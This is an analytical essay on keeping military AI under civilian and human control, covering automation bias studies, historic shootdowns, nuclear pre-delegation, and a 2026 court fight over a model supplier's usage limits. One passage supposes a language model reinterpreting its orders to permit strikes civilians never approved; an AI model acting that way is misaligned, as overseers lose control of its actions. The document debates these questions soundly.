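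Soldiers may distrust software and still approve its targets quickly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried checks described by journalists to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Experiments without that pressure or fatigue would miss two of these causes.

### What a time limit changes

Rosbach and colleagues varied the time limit, though with medical experts rather than soldiers. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with suggestions from an AI program. On each occasion, the pathologists had a time limit for half of the images.

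The AI program improved the pathologists' overall performance, but in about 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong suggestion from the program. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger because they moved further toward the program's answer.

Researchers measure this movement with the "weight of advice":

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

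A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an analyst expects a strike to kill 12 civilians, the software estimates four, and the analyst settles on eight. The weight is (8 − 12) / (4 − 12) = 0.5. If a shorter deadline raised the weight to 0.75, the analyst's final estimate would be six. A commander who had to refer any strike expected to kill more than seven civilians could then approve this one alone.

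Counting how often officers accept machine advice could miss the effect of a deadline. Under time pressure, the same number of officers may shift their judgment toward the advice, but each may shift it further. This is an inference from a small medical study.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward them and identified it as an F-14 fighter.

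The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack made the crew misread the data. One operator picked up a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a gunfight.

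Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a failure to trust automation and write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner. The investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis had data pointing to an airliner, which the crew had to interpret. The crew did not knowingly overrule a correct recommendation.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defense system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile.

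Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns to both human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system in its automatic settings.

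An order to trust the machine might have helped on the Vincennes, but it was part of the problem in the Patriot batteries. An order to doubt the machine would have had the opposite effects. In both cases, the crew needed to check the aircraft's path again. On the Vincennes, two altitude readings a few seconds apart would have shown that the airliner was climbing. In the Patriot case, a short delay would probably have exposed the false classification of the Tornado. A crew can learn to make such a check without deciding in advance whether to believe the machine.

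### What an officer risks by overruling a machine

Experiments seldom include the consequences that officers face afterward. An officer's choice can depend on how superiors will treat each kind of mistake as well as on whether the machine seems right. A simple model, which is an inference and not a finding about real officers, makes this visible. An officer who thinks only about blame will follow a machine's warning when

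q × R > (1 − q) × F

Here q is the probability that the warning is correct, R is what the officer loses by rejecting a correct warning, and F is what the officer loses by following a wrong one. If R is four times F, the officer follows any warning with more than a 20 percent chance of being correct, and so could be fairly sure that a warning was false and still act on it.

The Navy's treatment of two captains shows how unequal the consequences of firing and not firing can be. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had not fired to defend itself. The Navy relieved and reprimanded its captain, who then retired. About 14 months later, the captain of the Vincennes fired at what he thought was an attacker, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The cases differ in many ways, and neither captain was deciding whether to overrule a computer's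 recommendation. But an officer who compared them could conclude that it was safer to fire.

Other pressures make officers more cautious. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Approving a recommended strike on a building may kill a family, while rejecting it leaves things as they are, and nobody may ever learn that the target was real. This could help explain why the Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow software when collateral damage would be high. Officers may therefore follow machine warnings too readily when their own ship is in danger and reject sound advice when they are attacking.

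Accepting a machine's advice can also ease guilt over a bad outcome. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering," in which people share responsibility with a system or with the chain of command that authorized it. Records could make people more tempted to accept the advice. Investigators can easily blame a lieutenant who is on record as rejecting the software's warning, while a lieutenant who accepted a wrong warning can point to the software, the supplier and the officers who ordered its use.

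Rank probably matters too, although none of these experiments measured it. A captain who rejects a program's recommendation may also be contradicting a general who has praised the program or promised a certain number of strikes. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating officers determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or as something that slows work down. On this view, a commander who rewards speed will get quick approvals even from officers who don't particularly trust the software.

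Civilian leaders can influence the career consequences of following or overruling a machine because they oversee promotions, discipline and investigations. A defense secretary could require investigators to judge either choice by the evidence the officer had at the time. The officer would still be responsible for a careless decision, but would not be punished just because a reasonable one turned out badly.

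### Measured effects of countermeasures

Training is the most common recommendation. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not measure the effect of training, because the Army did not assign people at random to become cadets. If, as the nine-country survey suggests, people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with none, a short introductory course could increase automation bias. Training would need to include practice with the system's actual mistakes, so officers learn where it fails as well as how it works.

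Such practice takes time that the Pentagon's schedule may not allow. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves too little time to find out how a model fails. They expect fluent answers to encourage excessive trust, but they also expect operators to bypass models they have learned to distrust.

Information about a system's reliability can help people who know how to use it. In the airplane task, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched answers 8.5 percent of the time for the tested advisers and 4.6 percent for the others. Comparable civilians switched at almost the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These figures combine human and AI advisers, and they measure responses to a sentence about testing, which may differ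 from responses to a probability displayed beside each target.

In the Israeli experiments, explanations clearly made people more willing to use the software's advice. This helps if the advice is good, but a persuasive explanation of bad advice could make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. In the same research, the most effective designs got people to verify the output independently. A display that put the date of the latest satellite image beside the target, with a link to the image, would encourage such checks better than a paragraph explaining the program's confidence level.

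Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think before they consult an AI, and participants in several of these experiments did something similar. Those in the airplane and drone tasks recorded their own judgment before they saw the machine's, yet most of those in the drone task still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still moved toward the program's suggestions. Recording a judgment first therefore does not prevent automation bias. It might reduce the bias, but testing this would require a comparison group that saw the machine's answer at the start.

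Recording analysts' judgments before they see the software's output is useful for oversight. If an analyst marked a building as a school and changed the label after seeing the output, an investigator could find the change. A commander could also learn how often the software altered decisions and whether those changes were improvements. Without the record, agreement between an analyst and the software could mean either that the analyst reached the same conclusion independently or that the analyst copied the software's answer.

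None of these experiments tested a compulsory pause. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked but had nothing further to examine, and they still deferred to a robot that was guessing, so extra time alone may do little. A pause is more promising when new evidence will arrive during it, as in the Tornado case, or when a person must use it to make a particular check, such as opening a recent photograph. But in air defense, even a ten-second pause could let a real missile through.

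Any countermeasure that makes people more suspicious of machine advice can also make them reject good advice, and sometimes the safest course is not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

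Militaries could measure how often their analysts accept wrong recommendations and reject correct ones by adding test cases to their normal work, with safeguards to keep the cases from leading to real strikes. The experiments did not test this proposal. Suppose a headquarters plants 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones over a month. If analysts accept 30 of the wrong ones and reject five of the correct ones, they need to be more skeptical. If training reduces the wrong acceptances to ten but raises the wrong rejections to 40, it has mostly replaced one failure with the other. Testing analysts on a night shift, with a full queue and a commander waiting, would show more about automation bias in war than testing volunteers in a quiet room.

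## Decisions made in advance

Even a well-trained analyst can't check a recommendation when a missile will reach the ship in ten seconds. The usual answer is pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a further order. Civilians who pre-delegate still set the conditions for action but no longer decide when to act.

Long before nuclear weapons, naval commanders sailed with orders explaining what their governments expected of them once they were out of reach, as Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber conflict. Nuclear weapons made the problem of commanders who could not reach their governments more acute, and declassified papers show how one president tried to solve it.

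### Always and never

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), written before his theory of working and shirking, examines who controlled America's nuclear weapons. A government wants these weapons to always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. If a missile crew needs a code from Washington to fire, a rogue crew can't fire, but neither can a loyal one after Washington has been destroyed. Specialists such as Narang (2020) call the "always" aim positive control and the "never" aim negative control.

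Feaver and Geers add strict civilian control as a third aim, which can conflict with both of the others. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means of using the weapons, while under delegative control they entrust those means to officers. According to War on the Rocks, states have shifted between the two depending on how much they valued a rapid response. President Truman left American warheads in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but most of them passed to the military under Eisenhower.

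No arrangement satisfies both "always" and "never," as some invented figures show. Suppose an enemy's first strike has a 50 percent chance of silencing any one commander with launch authority, and each commander has a 0.1 percent chance per year of using the weapons wrongly.

| Commanders with authority | Chance that a first strike silences all of them | Chance of at least one wrongful use in 20 years |
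|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 13% |

Adding commanders makes retaliation more certain and a mistake more likely. Treating the commanders as independent in the calculation is optimistic, because one strike on the communications network could cut off all seven, and one false warning could mislead them all.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of American territory, and he then extended the idea to other attacks. A general authorization of May 1957 led to detailed instructions, which officials revised until 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes these instructions. The commanders given this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic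 Command.

The instructions listed the kinds of attack that could justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. A border skirmish would not qualify. Commanders held the authority only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting in the president's place.

Eisenhower wrote parts of the directive himself and had officials tighten the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation." At a meeting in June 1958, he said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out." Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to no one else. Eisenhower also asked the Pentagon to brief the commanders in person so that they would agree on the "letter and spirit" of the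 text.

The conditions still left a commander wide discretion. As Burr notes, they did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks alone, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

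He also had to trust his generals to respect the limits. In 1957, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy the planes before they took off. The scenarios Burr describes all begin with an enemy attack, so such a strike would have fallen outside them.

Feaver and Geers explain why a president might accept such risks. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president and the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, most of whom would have been unprepared to run a nuclear war even if they had survived. Passing command automatically from one officer to the next could have left several people acting as president whenever communications failed and returned. Advance instructions cost almost nothing, and they kept legal authority with the president because the officers would be carrying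 out his orders. But he gave up the chance to judge whether a particular attack justified a nuclear war.

### Locks and codes

Civilians later recovered some control through permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied aircraft with only a few American guards nearby. The armed forces later fitted locks to other weapons, but missile submarines went without them for decades because a code might not reach a submerged crew in wartime.

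A lock means that someone who has a weapon can't necessarily use it. It reduces the danger from thieves, allies and disobedient crews, but makes a response less certain. The Navy's submarines were at the other extreme. Their response was more certain, but it depended on the crew's discipline.

Locks and pre-delegation also conflict. An officer who may have to act after losing contact with Washington must already hold everything needed to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers observe that such an officer could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain. A lock therefore returns control to civilians only if the officer does not have the code.

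The public record doesn't show exactly when this kind of authority ended, or whether it did. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that documents suggest Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions. In 1976, the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of them. Today only the president can order a nuclear strike. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* presents this as the American way of keeping nuclear weapons under civilian control, but warns that it is precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise.

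### The railway timetables of 1914

Officers can also make decisions in advance that their political leaders do not fully understand. In the summer of 1914, the German army had one current plan for a major war, and it sent most of the troops west toward France. On August 1, a report from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to march the whole army east against Russia instead.

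Moltke told the Kaiser it was impossible. The deployment of a million men had taken a year of work, he said, and if the staff tried to improvise a new one, the army would arrive as a disorderly crowd without supplies. The report from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the attack in the west went ahead.

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that mobilization plans had trapped Europe's statesmen. In his account, railway schedules were so intricate, and each army so afraid of falling behind, that a step meant as a warning led quickly to war. If Taylor was right, the limit Moltke described was real.

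Others doubt that the timetables were so binding. General Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the staff's railway section, later published a study claiming that he could have moved much of the army east within about two weeks. Staabs had his section's reputation to defend, and nobody ever tested his schedule. The American scholar Marc Trachtenberg argued more broadly that political leaders in 1914 understood what mobilization meant and accepted the risk. If so, the leaders still made the decision, though the plans limited their options.

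Both sides can accept that the staff's earlier choices mattered. The army had kept a separate plan for a large eastern deployment until 1913, when the general staff stopped updating it. The railways limited what anyone could change in an afternoon, but officers had decided the year before to keep only one plan ready. The Kaiser was a monarch, not an elected civilian, but a president could get the same answer from a headquarters that had configured and tested its software for only one kind of campaign.

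### Settings as standing orders

A targeting program also contains decisions made earlier. It may be set to flag an object only when the probability of a correct identification is above 90 percent, to consider launchers and radars but not bridges, or to refer a strike for review if it is likely to kill more than a certain number of civilians. Rules of engagement similarly limit in advance what people may do. Treating a program's settings as pre-delegated decisions is an inference from the nuclear case. When an officer approves each strike, the settings determine what the officer sees. If software may start an action that people only monitor, as the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine reportedly foresees, the settings can also determine which actions it starts.

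Feaver and Geers anticipated part of this when they discussed cyberattacks, which can do their damage before a commander has gathered any evidence. They thought the equivalent of pre-delegation might therefore be an automated response, with authority built into the system instead of granted to an officer. They considered this acceptable for defensive steps such as isolating malicious code, which a defender can do without knowing who sent it. A counterattack is harder to justify in advance because the defender may hit the wrong country.

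The same distinction helps with physical weapons, though not perfectly. A ship's defenses can shoot down an incoming missile whoever fired it, and there is little time to ask. But Patriot batteries, which are also defensive, killed friendly airmen in 2003.

In May 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, proposed building far more of a commander's choices into software beforehand. Their Breaking Defense article, *Synthesized Command & Control*, argues that final human approval is not enough because, by the time a person sees a proposed strike, algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to choose. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would lose the software's speed. They would therefore translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that apply throughout the process.

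Their model borrows from signal processing. It divides a system's behavior, A, into slow components that should rarely change, such as policy limits and long-term goals, and fast ones that respond to local events. A weighting function, W, preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the situation. The result is S, the behavior the system actually shows. For example, a drone might change its route every few seconds, but a rule against attacking near a port would stay fixed.

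The proposal addresses a real weakness in final approval, but it's only a sketch. The article reports no trials, and it uses S for the system's behavior in the text but for supervisory constraints in its diagram's caption. It also doesn't explain how to turn a phrase such as "avoid widening the war" into a weight. Eisenhower could argue with his officials over a sentence, but a president would find it much harder to argue over a weighting function. The engineers who turned the phrases into weights would therefore decide part of the policy.

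As conditions become more dynamic, the model shifts influence from supervisory control to the system's autonomous response. This is a further difficulty, because the assumptions behind a preset weight are most likely to be out of date when conditions change quickly.

### Changing the human role with the situation

Annett (2026) had proposed a related idea three months earlier in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, arguing that the human role should change as a conflict develops. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, which suits decisions that could escalate a war. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, which allows the machine to act quickly. A person "near the loop" influences the goals, thresholds and framing of the problem. Authority would shift among these roles with tempo, uncertainty and the risk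 of escalation.

This is more realistic than a single rule for everything from an arms depot to an incoming missile. But tempo and escalation risk can conflict. Suppose a mobile launcher will fire in four minutes and is parked beside a base that may hold nuclear weapons. The short time is a reason to let the machine act, while the risk of escalation is a reason to wait for a person. Annett's essay does not specify which should take priority. Civilians could decide beforehand that escalation risk always does, and accept that some launchers would then fire.

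They would also have to decide who or what changes the mode. If a commander does it, the commander can reduce the human role just when superiors are hardest to reach. If software does it when the tempo passes a threshold, an enemy could trigger the change by sending a hundred cheap drones. Nuclear forces have a similar problem. Narang warns that some states may change their command arrangements as a crisis unfolds, which could seriously affect the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

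### A truce that looks like an attack

A condition that is sensible when written can be disastrous in a case nobody foresaw. In a hypothetical war, the enemy keeps missile launchers at inland bases and drives them to the coast to fire at ships. The defense secretary approves a rule that lets software move any launcher heading for the coast to the front of the queue for a quick strike. In the first month, 90 of the 100 launchers that make the trip are preparing to fire.

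The two governments then agree on a truce, under which the enemy must surrender its launchers at three ports. Another 100 launchers set off for the coast, but this time 98 of them are being taken there to be surrendered. The software correctly identifies every vehicle and its direction, but the share about to fire has fallen from 90 percent to 2 percent. Strikes on the other 98 would punish the enemy for keeping the agreement and could restart the war.

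The rule depended on the unwritten assumption that only an attacker would drive to the coast. More accurate image recognition would not help, because it was already perfect. An officer who knew about the truce could reject the strikes. But after a month in which nine out of ten alerts were right, the officer might approve the first few out of habit.

During the Cold War, Eisenhower's instructions referred to "Sino-Soviet forces," as if China and the Soviet Union would fight as one. By the 1960s the two were bitter rivals, yet a plan called Furtherance still provided, in some circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both if the president was dead or missing. Commanders following it could have destroyed China in response to an attack by the Soviet Union alone. In October 1968, Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against either country alone and keeping the response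 to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

A general with a letter from the president can consider whether the president would have wanted it to apply. Eisenhower relied on that judgment when he asked his commanders to learn the spirit of his instructions. A simple targeting program can't make it. A language model with access to news of the truce might detect the conflict, but if it were allowed to reinterpret its orders, it could also interpret them as permitting attacks on targets that civilians had never approved. One compromise is to let software hold a strike and request guidance whenever a condition doesn't seem to fit, but never let it widen the condition on its own.

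### Keeping AI out of the launch decision

Some governments have tried to exclude AI from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The case for automating retaliation is that an enemy has no reason to test a leader's nerve if the response doesn't depend on it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) traces this reasoning to the economist Thomas Schelling and his imagined "little black box." The Soviet Union built a system of this general kind, Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand.

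Johnson replies that nobody could stop such a device once someone had switched it on. Hackers might disable it or feed it false data, and the wrong combination of signals could start a war. Johnson acknowledges that arguments about nuclear escalation are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence. In 2023 he found the nuclear powers agreed that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighed any benefit.

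On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement is a political commitment without the legal force of a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

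The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by prohibiting the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Under the draft, a president could still delegate launch authority in advance to a general, but not to a program. Older rules did not bind presidents in this way. Under the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, adopted in 1956, the president alone decided what authority to give in advance.

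According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that ban. A ban on AI launch decisions also does not cover software that warns of an attack. Both omissions matter because a president with a few minutes to decide depends heavily on the warning and the list of options.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that a warning program detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be genuine. A president who heard that the system had never missed an attack might assume that most of them were genuine. A human would still make the decision, as both the Senate and the 2024 statement require, even if a faulty warning had largely determined it.

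### Civilian control over advance decisions

Pre-delegation can be compatible with civilian control, since officers who act within the president's conditions are obeying an order. But civilians have to write the conditions, or at least understand them well enough to change them. Feaver and Geers warn that political leaders and officers can come to understand a doctrine differently, and that a crisis is a bad time to discover this. If the conditions are built into software, a defense secretary could approve a plain-language list of them and have independent testers confirm that the program follows it. The House committee's draft would help by requiring procedures to identify which people authorize, supervise and end a use of force, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

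Civilians also need a way to call an action back. In the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander to alert bomber crews and other manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Nobody could recall a ballistic missile in flight. Civilians who approve a launch in advance therefore keep more control if the weapon is a drone that can turn around than if it is a ballistic missile.

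A recall works only if the message gets through, so someone has to decide what forces should do when they lose contact. Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders more authority when they couldn't reach the president, because the government feared that an enemy would destroy Washington to prevent a response. A drone over a city could follow the opposite rule and return home when it loses contact. An enemy could then defeat it by jamming its radio, but for most conventional strikes a failed mission is a smaller loss than an attack no one can stop.

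Later review was the weakest part of the nuclear arrangement. The public did not learn of the instructions until the early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published the first proof from official papers, and the instructions themselves appeared in 2001, still partly censored. Some secrecy was reasonable, since an enemy who knows the exact conditions can look for a way around them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also feared that allied governments would learn of the plan and try to restrict it or expel American forces. But the secrecy also denied voters and most of Congress the chance to object.

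Congress now gets more information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that includes the reason and the expected duration. Since the directive covers weapons, changing the settings of a program that only recommends targets would not require such a notice.

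A waiver can outlast its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress when this happens. They also suggest that Congress could make detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that it has to reconsider them. Targeting conditions could also expire, but renewing them would take up civilian officials' time. If a secretary had to renew 40 conditions every three days and spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take more than three hours a day. Renewing them every 30 days would take 20 minutes a day, but a condition could then stay in force for weeks after a truce.

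Linking expiry to events would avoid some of that trade-off. The order to strike launchers heading for the coast could lapse when a ceasefire began, and every advance authority could end when the president who granted it left office. Under that second rule, Kennedy would have had to decide whether to renew Eisenhower's instructions.

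## Suppliers that can withhold AI and machines that cannot refuse orders

A president can withdraw authority given to a general in advance. The software that may soon carry such authority usually comes from a private company, which trains it, replaces it with new versions and may object to some of its uses. The classical theories of civilian control concern civilians and officers, and they give no separate role to a company that makes advisory software. Unlike a rifle manufacturer, which has no say over where a soldier aims, a company that trains a language model helps decide which requests the model will refuse, and these may change with next year's version.

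### Expertise outside the government

Governments want private experts to be as capable as possible and also want to control them. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that no government can maximize both competence and control. Close supervision reduces the speed and independence that made a company worth hiring. A company left alone may do poor work, which Johansen and Kruck call shirking, using the term more narrowly than Feaver does. It may also build things the government doesn't want, or let what it builds reach a rival state, which they call slippage.

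In their theory, how a government handles the trade-off depends on how fast technology is changing and how strongly the country is competing with other powers.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state pools its own resources with those of companies |
| Strong | Moderate | It relies on voluntary codes and a few flexible contract terms |
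| Moderate | Strong | It builds the technology itself |
| Strong | Strong | It buys from companies under strict rules, with monitoring and penalties |

Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons from collaboration to soft regulation, then to attempts to build in-house capacity, and finally to hard regulation. They expect no policy to last, because each leaves officials unhappy about what they gave up.

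The theory is hard to refute because whether competition counts as "strong" depends partly on how officials perceive it. An analyst who infers those perceptions from the policy can make the theory fit any policy change. The theory is right, however, that a government that tightens its rules may lose the supplier it most wanted, as the Pentagon found in 2026.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic had worked closely with the American military before the two fell out. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited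 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He was speaking there as the developer of the product. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, but revising the law is normally up to Congress.

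The limit on lethal autonomous warfare still allowed decision aids, so Claude could summarize intelligence or help plan a strike as long as a person decided. In effect, a private contract restricted Claude to an advisory role more firmly than Directive 3000.09 did, since the directive bans no class of autonomous weapon. This comparison is an inference, but it helps explain why a few words in a contract led to a dispute about who commands the armed forces.

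Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the designation treated the company as a danger, even though the threat to use the Defense Production Act treated it as essential to national security.

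Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. That same afternoon, Trump's order to attack Iran reached Central Command, which was reportedly still using Claude through Maven.

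Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the latest contract language, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and each led to its own lawsuit. One, a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic in March and again on August 27, after seeing the government's evidence. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misapplied the statute.

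Her reasoning depended on how the military receives the software. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it. The company cannot see the military's prompts, change the model after delivery or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

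The other law, from 2018, is broader, and the federal appeals court in Washington hears challenges to it. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war. On September 25, the court ruled two to one for the government.

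Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department thought necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges in the majority accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but noted that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

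Much of the factual disagreement between the courts arises because Lin considered the model already installed, which its maker cannot alter, while Katsas considered the models the Pentagon would need next. The Pentagon's strategy of adopting leading models within 30 days of release strengthens Katsas's point, because each replacement makes the Pentagon depend on the supplier's latest choices. Testing can catch a new refusal before a model enters service, but it can't produce a version without that refusal.

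Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, so the designation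 under the 2018 law remained in force.

### Who may say no

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president who uses force badly but not the head of a software company. A supplier that blocks a lawful use ordered by elected leaders therefore takes the decision away from people who answer to the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

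Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An executive taking such a call during an attack would have more influence over the operation than the law gives the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage limits, but having to call for even an occasional exception would make carrying out an order depend on a private company's approval.

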